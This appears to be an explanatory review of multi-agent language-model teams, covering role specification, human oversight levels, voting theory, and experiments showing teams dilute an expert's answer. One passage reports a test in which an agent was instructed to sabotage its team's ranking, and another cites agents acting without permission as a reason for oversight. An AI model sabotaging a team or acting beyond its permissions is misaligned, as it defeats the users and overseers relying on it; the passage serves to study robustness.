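# Teams of AI agents: when roles and workflows must be specified, and when a person must oversee high-stakes use

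## What a team of AI agents is, and the advice at issue

A team of AI agents, which researchers usually call a multi-agent system, is a group of two or more programs that work on one task and pass messages or results to one another. Each agent runs on a large language model, which is software that produces text in reply to text, and uses it to choose actions as well as words. The builder of a team has to decide how much to specify in advance about which agent does what, in what order, and where a person must check the work before it continues. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, advised builders to specify the agents' roles and workflow and to keep human oversight for high-stakes uses.

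### Agents and teams

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads the task and picks an action, such as a web search or a payment. The program carries the action out and feeds the result back, and the model picks again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in three steps:

aₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(aₜ), hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

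Here hₜ is the history so far, which starts with the task. The language model supplies π, the rule that turns a history into the next action aₜ. E is the environment (such as a website or file system), which returns an observation oₜ. The program then appends the action and the observation to the history, shown by ⊕. The loop ends when the task is done or it reaches a preset limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

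*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares different kinds of agent software using a request for a four-day trip from Boston to New York on a budget of $500, with a web search and a calculator as the tools. A single agent keeps everything it finds in one history. It might search for fares, then for hotels, add up the prices, find the total too high, look for a cheaper hotel and write the itinerary.

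The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on how to define "agent". It instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a stricter definition. It uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for those in which code written in advance fixes the path. Research on teams mostly follows the looser usage, so a model working at a fixed point in a sequence still counts as an agent.

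Kim and colleagues count a system as single-agent if all the reasoning happens in one loop, even when the model uses tools or criticises its own drafts. In a team, each agent has its own history and learns what the others have found only through messages. If the agent in charge of flights finds that the only cheap fare lands after midnight, the agent in charge of hotels will not know to look for late check-in unless a message includes the arrival time. Messages are shorter than the histories behind them, so some information is lost, which Kim and colleagues call a coordination tax. In return, the agents can work in parallel and, as IMDA points out, the builder can set each agent's tools and permissions separately, for example by giving the credit card only to the member of the travel team that needs it.

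### Four ways to arrange a team

The simplest arrangement has independent agents and a vote. Four agents each plan the New York trip without seeing one another's work, and a program takes the most common answer. This suits questions with short answers, such as which of three fares is cheapest after baggage fees. Whole itineraries rarely match closely enough to count votes. (The "independent" teams in the experiments of Kim and colleagues did not vote at all: a final step merely joined the members' outputs together, which matters when reading their results.)

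In a team with a central orchestrator, one agent divides the request among workers, for example giving flights to one and hotels to another, and combines their results. The designer must decide how the orchestrator combines results, whether it can overrule a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what ends the work. Anthropic recommends this design for tasks whose subtasks can't be predicted in advance, because the orchestrator defines them after seeing the request.

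In open discussion, no agent is in charge. All four read the request and propose plans, then read one another's proposals and revise their own over several rounds until they agree on a plan or choose one by vote.

A fixed pipeline leaves the fewest decisions to the agents. The developer specifies that a planner runs first, followed by a flight agent, a hotel agent and a budget agent, each receiving the previous one's output. Ordinary code between two steps can reject, say, any plan that costs more than $500.

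The arrangements differ a good deal in how many model calls they need. If each of n agents takes up to k steps, independent work needs about n × k calls, and discussion or orchestration multiplies that by roughly the number of rounds. Four agents taking five steps each make about 20 calls when they work alone and about 60 over three rounds of discussion. Real systems also mix the arrangements, for instance by letting an orchestrator's workers message one another directly.

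Orogat and colleagues ran the trip request through two widely used toolkits with the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. In LangGraph, where the developer draws the path as a graph, each of the four agents ran once, for four model calls and 138 tokens (word fragments) of input. In CrewAI, the planner delegated to the flight, hotel and budget agents while the program was running. The same request took seven calls and 2,677 tokens, partly because each specialist needed a second turn to read its tool's output. One easy request doesn't show which plan was better, but it gives an idea of how many more calls and tokens are used when the agents divide the work themselves.

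### Roles, workflows and self-organisation

In a role specification, the designer sets out an agent's responsibilities, procedure, tools and authority. An instruction to add up the prices with the calculator, send any plan above $500 back to the hotel agent and never make a payment covers all four. "You are an experienced travel accountant" gives little more than a title. A workflow fixes the order in which agents act, what each one receives, who checks the result and when the work stops.

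A team can have written roles without a fixed order of work, or a fixed order without distinct roles. Orogat and colleagues classify toolkits by what controls the order of work. In those they call role-based, such as CrewAI, each agent has a written role, and the agents decide at run time which of them works next. Conversely, a developer could put four agents with identical instructions into a strict sequence. Evidence that roles help therefore does not by itself show that a fixed order helps.

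A self-organising team has no specified roles or workflow. Its members receive the task and one another's messages, and they decide through those messages how to divide the work, if at all.

### The borrowed company

Many of the best-known early agent teams imitated a software firm. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows the waterfall model, in which design, coding and testing follow one another in strict order. It splits each phase into small subtasks and assigns each one to a pair of agents, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, who talk until they agree. They pass only the agreed solution, not the conversation, to the next phase. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, lists the system's seven job titles: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester.

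Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, copied the paperwork as well. They wrote the standard operating procedures of a software company into the agents' instructions and gave each of five roles a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. The agents exchange documents instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues worried about distortion, as in a game of telephone, and about idle talk (their example has an architect asking a product manager about lunch). *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), which used the original code as a baseline, sets out the sequence:

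1. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a system design, with a file structure and interfaces.
3. The project manager reads the design and issues a task list.
4. The engineer writes the files one at a time.
5. The tester writes tests, runs the code and debugs it, for up to five rounds.

Each role watches a shared message pool for particular kinds of document and acts only when one arrives.

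*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is modelled less closely on a company. The toolkit lets a developer define agents by function, such as writing code, running it or checking the output. The developer can script the order of the conversation or have a manager agent pick the next speaker. A person can also join the conversation, and the developer sets how often the program prompts that person for input. AutoGen has since split into two projects.

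Hong and colleagues argued for giving agents operating procedures because such procedures had worked in human companies, and then reported better scores on coding tests. But they tested job titles, structured documents and running the code together, so any one of these could account for most of the improvement.

### Human oversight and high stakes

Human oversight is a person's power to approve, correct or stop what a system does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes it as supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system, so someone who can only watch would not usually count. The three main forms of oversight differ in when the person gets involved.

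Approval comes before an action. The travel team finds a fare, stops, and buys the ticket only after the traveller says yes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent which asks after taking an irreversible action has only notified someone. Approval also takes time, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes limiting the delay by having the software track which steps depend on the held action and let the rest continue. While the fare awaits approval, the team can keep searching for restaurants, but a hotel booking that depends on the arrival time has to wait.

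In monitoring, a person watches the agents' actions as they occur and can pause or halt them. The person needs a working stop control as well as a screen to watch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, lists interruptibility as a principle separate from human oversight.

Review happens after the run, using the finished itinerary, the receipts or a log. It can correct a plan that nobody has acted on yet and improve the next run, but it cannot recover the money spent on a non-refundable fare.

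People also do part of the oversight before the agents start. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they set limits and drafted plans with their agents, as well as watching and reviewing the work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats such limits as a separate mode of oversight, meant for systems that act too fast or too independently for anyone to step in. The two parts of the advice overlap here, because a limit such as a $500 spending cap is both a form of oversight and a line in the budget agent's role specification.

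IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent asks for approval only before significant steps, and at the third, only before critical ones, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the fourth, the agent doesn't ask for approval, and a person may audit the record later. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so somebody has to decide which actions need a person's attention.

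"High-stakes" is the usual name for those actions, but Pappu and colleagues do not define it. The stakes of an action can be judged by how bad the worst plausible result would be, whether it could be reversed, and who would bear the harm. A non-refundable hotel booking may call for different treatment from one with free cancellation, even at the same price. A traveller who sends agents shopping with a personal credit card has accepted the risk, whereas the customers of a travel agency that does the same may not know that agents are involved. By this definition, stakes depend more on the action than on the profession, although laws tend to draw the line by listing areas of use. A hospital's team that sorts published articles may be doing low-stakes work, and the travel team's work stops being low-stakes once it handles passports.

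### What the advice rests on

The advice is one cautiously worded sentence in the discussion section of a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Pappu and colleagues write that current teams "will likely require explicit role specification and workflow design", and that until models can use expertise on their own, "human oversight will likely remain essential for high-stakes applications". Just before this, they suggest that workflow design is too shallow a fix and that a real remedy may lie in how developers train models. The advice to practitioners is therefore an interim measure.

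Pappu and colleagues had four models without assigned roles discuss a problem for four rounds, speaking in random order, and took the majority of their final answers as the team's answer. The teams did worse than their best member could do alone, even when told who that member was. The experiments didn't compare teams with and without roles, and no person checked a team's answer before it became final, so the advice to specify roles and workflows and the advice to have a person oversee high-stakes use are both inferences.

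Assigning roles could plausibly stop a team from wasting its expert's knowledge, since a workflow could route each question to the member most likely to know the answer. But a badly designed workflow could also waste that knowledge, by handing the expert's answer to an editor whose job is to reconcile all views. The finding that teams without roles waste their expert's knowledge would also support giving the job to the strongest single agent instead of a team. Deciding between these readings requires experiments that change only the roles while keeping the models and the task the same, as well as comparisons with one agent working alone.

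The case for human oversight is less direct. It assumes that a person will notice when a team has abandoned the right answer, but the experiments included no human reviewer, so the support has to come from studies of people who review the output of AI systems. Pappu and colleagues also tie the need for oversight to the misuse of expertise, which could suggest that the need would end once models learn to defer to experts. But an agent that buys the wrong ticket without permission is also a reason for oversight, even if the team uses its expert well. A reviewer who is given only the finished itinerary will see the team's compromise, and will see the expert's original proposal only if the workflow passes it on.

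## When a group should follow its best member

Pappu and colleagues judged each team by whether it did as well as its best member. But a group can sometimes be more accurate by voting than by following its best member, and mathematicians have worked out the conditions in some detail.

### A vote among equals

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the first result of this kind in 1785. Suppose n people (n odd) choose between two answers. Each is right with the same probability p, and each errs independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

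P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k members who are right. If p is above one half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. Three members who are each right 60% of the time give a majority that is right 64.8% of the time. Five give 68.3%, and 101 give about 98%. Below one half the effect reverses, so three members at 40% give a majority at 35.2%.

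When there are more than two possible answers, the group takes the most common one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* includes a version of the theorem for this case, in which p can be below one half as long as the right answer is more likely than each wrong one. Self-consistency, which means sampling one model several times and taking its most common answer, relies on the same effect.

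The theorem applies to one question at a time. In *PACE*, a framework for comparing agent teams with single agents at equal cost, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) warns that the gain from voting on a whole test can differ from the gain that the average accuracy would predict. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard two-answer questions, and a model is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones, for an average of 60%. A vote of five samples scores 99% on the easy questions but only 16% on the hard ones, which lowers the average to 57.7%.

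### Unequal members

Members usually differ in skill. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members want the same thing but aren't equally good at finding it, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. If the members err independently and the two answers are equally likely at the start, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which a member with accuracy p has the weight

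w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The weight follows from Bayes' rule. A vote from a member with accuracy p multiplies the odds on the answer the member chose by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

Suppose a team has an expert who is right 90% of the time and two other members who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right when all three are right (32.4%), when the expert and one other are right (43.2%), or when the expert is wrong and both others are right (3.6%). That totals 79.2%, compared with 90% for the expert alone. The expert's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. The other two together can't outvote the expert, so the best rule is to follow the expert every time.

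It takes six members who are each right 60% of the time, all agreeing, to outweigh this expert. Their combined odds are 1.5⁶, or 11.4, against the expert's 9, while five would reach only 7.6. A weighted vote of the expert and six such members is right 90.1% of the time, barely better than the expert's 90% alone. A simple majority of the same seven is right 79.3% of the time, almost the same as a majority of the expert and two such members.

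Following the best member is no longer the best choice when that member is only slightly better than the others. If three members are right 70%, 65% and 65% of the time, the two weaker ones together outweigh the strongest, and a simple majority vote is right 74.1% of the time.

How often each rule is best depends on how members' skill varies. Berend and Sapir (2006), in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, reproduce a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush that drew each member's accuracy at random between 50% and 100%. In groups of three, following the most accurate member was the best rule 67.5% of the time, and a simple majority was best the other 32.5%. In groups of five, following the most accurate member was best 19.9% of the time and a simple majority only 2.2%. In the remaining cases an intermediate rule was best, most often one that gave the most accurate member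 two votes, the next three one vote each, and the fifth none. These percentages measure how often each rule was the best available, not how often it gave the right answer.

All this assumes that the accuracies are known. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examine the case where the group must estimate them from past results. An agent that has been right in all of its five trials has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, which five trials can't justify. For short records they analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. But this weight can never exceed one half, so it can't make full use of a single very strong member. Outweighing an expert who is 99% accurate takes twelve agreeing members who are each 60% accurate under the logarithmic weights, but only five under the safer ones. To follow its expert, a team therefore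 needs a record long enough to show who the expert is, and a separate record for each kind of question if different kinds have different experts.

### Shared errors

The weakest assumption is independence. Voters can make the same errors even if they never influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists common causes that are enough to make errors coincide, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and distractions that affect everyone. For example, four agents that read the same out-of-date fare table can all get the fare wrong without exchanging a message.

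One way to measure the damage is to ask how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. For K votes whose pairwise correlation is ρ, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. In 16 samples from one small model (Llama 3.1 8B) on a multiple-choice exam, the average correlation was 0.49, so they were worth about 1.9 independent samples. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes, and some of the measured correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. Still, it shows why six agreeing agents may not outweigh an expert after all. If the six always give the same answer, their agreement counts as one vote, with odds of 1.5 compared with the expert's 9.

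Shared causes also limit how accurate a large group can be. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. As such a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the shared evidence supports the right answer, plus half the share on which it favors neither answer. If the evidence supports the wrong answer on 15% of questions, a crowd of any size can be right at most 85% of the time, so an expert who has better evidence and is right 90% of the time will beat it.

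### Replacing one's judgment or weighing it

Philosophers disagree about what a member should do on learning that someone else is the expert. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's directive should replace the reasons it already takes into account, rather than being added to them. His justification is that people sometimes act better on the reasons that apply to them by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief, arguing that if I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes, that belief should replace my own reasoning on the matter.

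When the 90% expert and a 60% colleague disagree on a two-answer question, the expert is right six times out of seven. If the colleague overrules the expert every time they disagree, the pair's accuracy falls to 60%, the same as the colleague's alone. Overruling the expert occasionally also lowers accuracy, unless the colleague chooses those occasions well.

On the rival view, the expert's opinion is very strong evidence, to be weighed with everything else one knows. Jennifer Lackey, who defends this view, argues that someone who sets aside all their own reasons has no grounds to reject an outrageous claim. For example, a hotel agent that simply defers to the flight agent would accept a fare for the wrong month, even though it can see the right dates in the request.

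In small teams the two views often lead to the same answer. The weighted vote counts everybody, as the rival view requires, but the 90% expert still outvotes two colleagues every time. The views differ when a member knows something that the expert doesn't. If the hotel agent has only reread the documents that the flight agent used, its doubts rest on evidence that the flight agent has already considered, and counting them separately would count that evidence twice. If it has just learned that the hotel's front desk closes at ten, the team should use that information regardless of who is the better judge of flights. An agent told to defer should therefore still have a way to report facts that the expert may not have.

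### Showing that an answer is right

An expert can also win the others over by showing them why the answer is right. The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) studied when this works in human groups. They distinguished tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, such as a mathematics problem, from matters of judgment or taste. For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must share a system for settling the question and have enough information to do so. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who has it needs the ability, time and will to explain it. Laughlin and Ellis proposed that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer members need to hold it at the start for the group to adopt it.

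According to Pappu and colleagues, research has found that human groups can match their best member when they can identify that member and the answer can be shown to be correct. Groups that don't know who the expert is usually do better than their average member but worse than their best. The agent teams, by contrast, tended to compromise even when told who the expert was.

In the travel team, anyone can check which fare is cheapest after baggage fees by adding up the numbers. Showing that a traveller will like one neighbourhood better than another is much harder, so a minority that is right about this depends on the others trusting it.

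### When talk can add information

Discussion makes votes less independent, but it can also make the voters more accurate, and which effect is larger depends partly on what the members know beforehand. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, approach this through the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

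I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from. Tran and Kiela prove that an ideal single agent is therefore at least as accurate: it could produce the same messages itself and apply the team's own rule to them.

The conclusion assumes an ideal agent, but real models overlook facts in long texts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the degraded version contains more information than the team's messages. A team that filters a long document well could therefore do better than a single agent that reads it badly.

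Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's Proposition 3.1 makes a similar argument about the members of a team. Let X_shared be what every agent receives and X₁ to X_K what each agent alone receives. If

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

the private material adds nothing about the answer to what everyone already has. The transcript of any discussion is made from the private material, the shared material and chance, so it adds nothing either. Four agents with the same request and the same search results cannot inform one another in this sense.

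The agents might still help one another think. The proposition describes a perfect reader of the evidence, whereas an actual model often improves when it uses more computation on the same text. That computation could go to discussion or to drawing more independent samples, and the proposition doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation. It also assumes that no new information arrives from outside, such as the result of running a program.

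Agents that hold different evidence can gain a great deal by combining it. In an extreme example from *PACE*, three agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of the bits give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. Voting doesn't help, because each agent on its own can only guess. Private evidence is necessary for the gain but not sufficient, because the agents must also share what they know and someone must combine it correctly.

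### When talk lowers accuracy

Proposition 3.2 of *PACE* gives a simple model of what a round of discussion does to accuracy. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent turns right during the round, and b the chance that a right agent turns wrong. If a share p of the agents is right beforehand, the expected change is

(1 − p)a − pb = a − p(a + b)

This is zero when p equals

p* = a / (a + b)

Above p*, more agents abandon right answers than find them, and accuracy falls. If a wrong agent has a chance a = 0.3 of being corrected in each round, and a right one has a chance b = 0.1 of being misled, then p* = 0.75. A team whose agents are right 90% of the time falls to 84% after one round, 80.4% after two and 78.2% after three. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%, and both teams approach 75%. Discussion makes the more accurate team worse, even though a wrong agent is three times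 as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled, because that team has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

In the model, a team's average can also rise while the member it should have followed becomes less reliable. With the same rates and the members at 90%, 60% and 60%, one round lowers the expert to 84% and raises the others to 66%. The team's average rises from 70% to 72%.

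A way to check answers raises the threshold. Suppose a test accepts 90% of changes from a wrong answer to a right one, but only 10% of changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Then a becomes 0.27, b becomes 0.01, and the threshold rises to 96%. This helps explain why discussion suits problems whose answers can be demonstrated, because members can adopt corrections and reject mistakes.

The main weakness of the model is that it holds a and b constant, however many of the other agents are right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats this as a simplified reference case. If agents instead switch in proportion to the number who disagree with them, and right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, average accuracy doesn't change, but the majority vote can still become less accurate. For example, when agents copy one another at random, their answers become more alike until the group is unanimous. If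 five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time at first, but its accuracy drifts back towards 60% as they copy one another.

Builders also can't use a threshold calculated from a transcript to explain that same transcript, because the threshold is only another way of stating whether accuracy went up or down. Agents that ignore the others and answer again will switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right by chance. To measure how much the agents influence each other, an experimenter has to compare the discussion with a run in which they answer again without seeing any messages.

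### Who gets the influence

In an open discussion nobody sets the weights, but the members still end up with unequal influence. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, model this with an equation from the study of human opinion:

bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ)Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's belief after round t, given as a probability for each possible answer, and sᵢ is its belief before the discussion. The agent's stubbornness γᵢ is the weight it gives to that first belief. A share αᵢ of the remaining weight goes to its current belief, and the rest is divided among the other agents' beliefs according to the weights wᵢⱼ. If the process settles, the team's final belief is a weighted average of the first beliefs, so the discussion amounts to a weighted vote whose weights can change from one question to the next.

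Bause and colleagues fitted the equation to five-round discussions of multiple-choice questions among five agents. The teams usually reached consensus, and a few agents had most of the influence. They also trained a statistical model to predict, from the agents' first beliefs and related measures, whether a given agent would become the most influential. It was right about 90% of the time, though with five agents, always predicting "no" would be right about 80% of the time. Confidence was among the strongest predictors, especially confidence relative to the other agents. They measured confidence by how concentrated an agent's first belief was on one answer. More accurate agents also tended to have more influence, as did stubborn ones.

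Following the most confident agent works well if agents are confident where they are accurate and unsure elsewhere. For example, five agents might be choosing among four answers. One puts 90% on the right answer, while each of the others puts 60% on the same wrong answer and 10% on the right one. Averaging their beliefs gives the wrong answer about 49% and the right one 26%, whereas following the most confident agent gives the right answer. But if the agent with 90% confidence is wrong, following it makes the whole group wrong.

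Under the general condition given by Bause and colleagues, a discussion beats the best single member if the gain from having different experts on different questions, plus the benefit of averaging varied beliefs, exceeds the loss from giving influence to the wrong agents. A builder can test part of this beforehand by checking whether the agents' more confident answers are right more often.

The model describes persuasion better than the pooling of evidence. In the three-bit example, every agent starts out giving odd and even a 50% chance each, so any weighted average of their beliefs is also 50%, even though the agents could settle the question by sharing what they saw.

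Bause and colleagues also gave some agents roles, such as doctor, mathematician or careless student, and found that an agent's role could change its influence. They suggest that other agents may respond to how confident an agent seems. A role may therefore affect which agent a team follows even if it adds nothing to what that agent knows.

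## Experiments on teams that receive no roles

Pappu and colleagues judged their teams of four agents without roles by two standards from organisational psychology. A team has weak synergy if it does at least as well as the average of its members, and strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member. Their teams consistently had weak synergy. Whether they had strong synergy depends on the task, and for some tasks also on how one defines the best member.

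The agents first answered separately, which gave each one an individual score, and then shared their answers. Four rounds of discussion followed. In each round, every agent spoke once and could read the whole conversation up to that point. A majority vote then decided the team's answer, and ties were broken at random.

### Rankings with a planted expert

Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival, agents rank 15 items by their importance for the survival of a crashed spacecraft's crew. Lost at Sea is the same exercise after a fire on a yacht. The error score is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in the official ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random one averages about 75. In Student Body President, agents rank four candidates, and a random order averages an error of 5. The facts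 that all the agents have point to the wrong ranking, and agents need the remaining, hidden facts to correct it.

To create an expert, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the official reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. Each team consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, GPT-4o-mini agents, or two of each. Some teams had to work out who the expert was. For others, the researchers named the expert, told everyone to start from the expert's complete ranking, and warned against compromise and averaging. Other teams had four experts, all with the same material. The average errors were as follows.

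| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, so the teams' main problem there was failing to follow the expert even when they knew who it was. Naming the expert helped more on the election task, where teams that had to find the expert themselves did worse than a random order would have done because the facts they shared were misleading.

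The last column shows a check on whether long conversations introduce errors regardless of who takes part. Four experts talking for four rounds did about as well as one expert alone, with the same number of agents, number of rounds and voting rule as the other teams. When only one of the four had the expert's material, the error on the NASA task rose from about 16 to about 25. The loss therefore comes from the unequal distribution of knowledge, not from noise in the communication. The check is small, with nine runs per task. Agents with identical information also have little to argue about, so the result shows that discussion doesn't damage what everyone already knows, but it is weaker evidence about how well one agent can pass its knowledge on.

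Pappu and colleagues also split the expert's material among the four agents. On the NASA task, the teams' error was about 29 even when the instructions listed who knew what, compared with about 16 for one agent with all the material. The election task was an exception. Once the teams knew which agent had information on which candidate, their error fell to 3.8, too close to the expert's 2.6 to show a clear shortfall in 30 runs.

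### How the expert's view gets diluted

To find out what went wrong in the conversations, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, label about 30 discussions per task in which the team knew which member was the expert. The labels covered whether non-experts deferred, adopting the expert's view because of its knowledge, or proposed an "integrative compromise" between the expert's view and their own. They also covered whether the expert kept its position or made concessions. Two people checked a sample of 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

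In one NASA discussion, the expert explained that a portable heating unit mattered little because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in suits that regulate temperature. Another agent called these valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

On the NASA task, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), as did teams whose expert conceded more (0.58). Teams that deferred more to their expert fell behind by less (−0.44). The election task showed the same pattern more strongly, but none of the correlations was statistically significant on Lost at Sea. These correlations also can't establish the cause, because a team whose expert's ranking is far from everyone else's has both more to compromise about and more accuracy to lose.

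Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents, and larger teams fell further short of their expert on all three tasks. Each team had only one expert, so every added agent was a non-expert, and the expert's share of the final vote fell from a half to an eighth. The comparison therefore measures the effect of outnumbering an expert, which may differ from the effect of enlarging a team whose members are equally good.

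The tendency to compromise may also have a benefit. In another experiment, no agent had expert material, but one received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team's result worse. The teams' scores barely changed. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise reduces a saboteur's influence just as it reduces an expert's. That is plausible, though a majority vote limits what any single agent can do even if nobody compromises. The experiment had only three runs per condition, and a saboteur that defends the worst possible ranking is easy to resist. One that moved two important items by a few places might do more harm.

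Better instructions did help on the NASA task. Pappu and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on its results, and cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone had an error of 13.6, so the new prompt closed two thirds of the gap. But the best prompt described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy. A builder who can identify the expert that reliably can use the expert's answer and skip the discussion.

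Pappu and colleagues hypothesize that the agents compromise because of alignment training, the stage of development that makes models helpful and agreeable. They did not test this by comparing trained models with versions that had not been through that stage. The experiment's voting rule may also have contributed. Each agent had one equal vote at the end, so an expert who persuaded nobody lost. If votes were instead weighted optimally by expertise, the expert would often decide the outcome. Both models in the ranking tasks were small and date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

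Some evidence on the voting rule comes from a different kind of team, one made of copies of a single small model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recounts the final votes of such teams, weighting them by confidence in some cases and dropping the least confident votes in others. No rule changed accuracy by more than about five points. But none of the copies is consistently more expert than the others, so these results don't show how much a team would gain by giving a known expert more votes.

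Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that another agent's stated track record influenced the answers of three small models more than its professional title did. They also compared debate with a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Debate improved on a vote over the agents' first answers by at most about one percentage point. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after solitary reconsideration. A person who checks a team's work should therefore be careful about treating agreement as confirmation.

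### Benchmark questions, and what the headline figure measures

In the second half of their study, Pappu and colleagues planted no expert. They used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

- MMLU Pro, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science
- SimpleQA, short factual questions
- the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), very hard specialist questions
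- MATH-500, mathematics problems

Each team combined four models of unequal strength. The MMLU Pro team, for example, had GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Different models are right on different questions, so the expert changes from question to question.

Pappu and colleagues summarise the results with the relative synergy gap:

gap = (B − T) / B

T is the team's accuracy. B is the at-least-one-correct bound, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly before the discussion. A team that always picked the right member would score B. On MMLU Pro, B is 91.8% and T is 86.0%, so the gap is (91.8 − 86.0) / 91.8 = 6.3%. For the ranking tasks, the gap is the percentage by which the team's error exceeds the expert's. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gap in the last column.

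| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team | Team told the expert for each question | Best single model | At least one correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 | 14.4% |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 | 18.1% |
| HLE | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 | 41.1% |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 20.3% |

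The range in the last column, 6.3% to 41.1%, is the study's main result. It measures how far teams fall short of what they would get by "simply trusting whichever member was right", as Pappu and colleagues put it in a plain-language summary. That standard is much higher than the performance of a team's best model, and no team can count on reaching it, because some of the right answers are luck. If four agents guess at random among four options, at least one is right 68% of the time, but nothing in their answers shows which.

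The teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four of the benchmarks. With 100 questions per benchmark, that is a difference of at most two answers, well within chance. For these results, the team needed at least 24 model calls per question, while its best member alone needed one. The only large loss was 10.5 points on MATH-500, and most of it seems to come from the form of the discussion. The same models scored 70% with a standard debate procedure and 71% when they could choose to stay silent in a round, both within 4 points of the best model.

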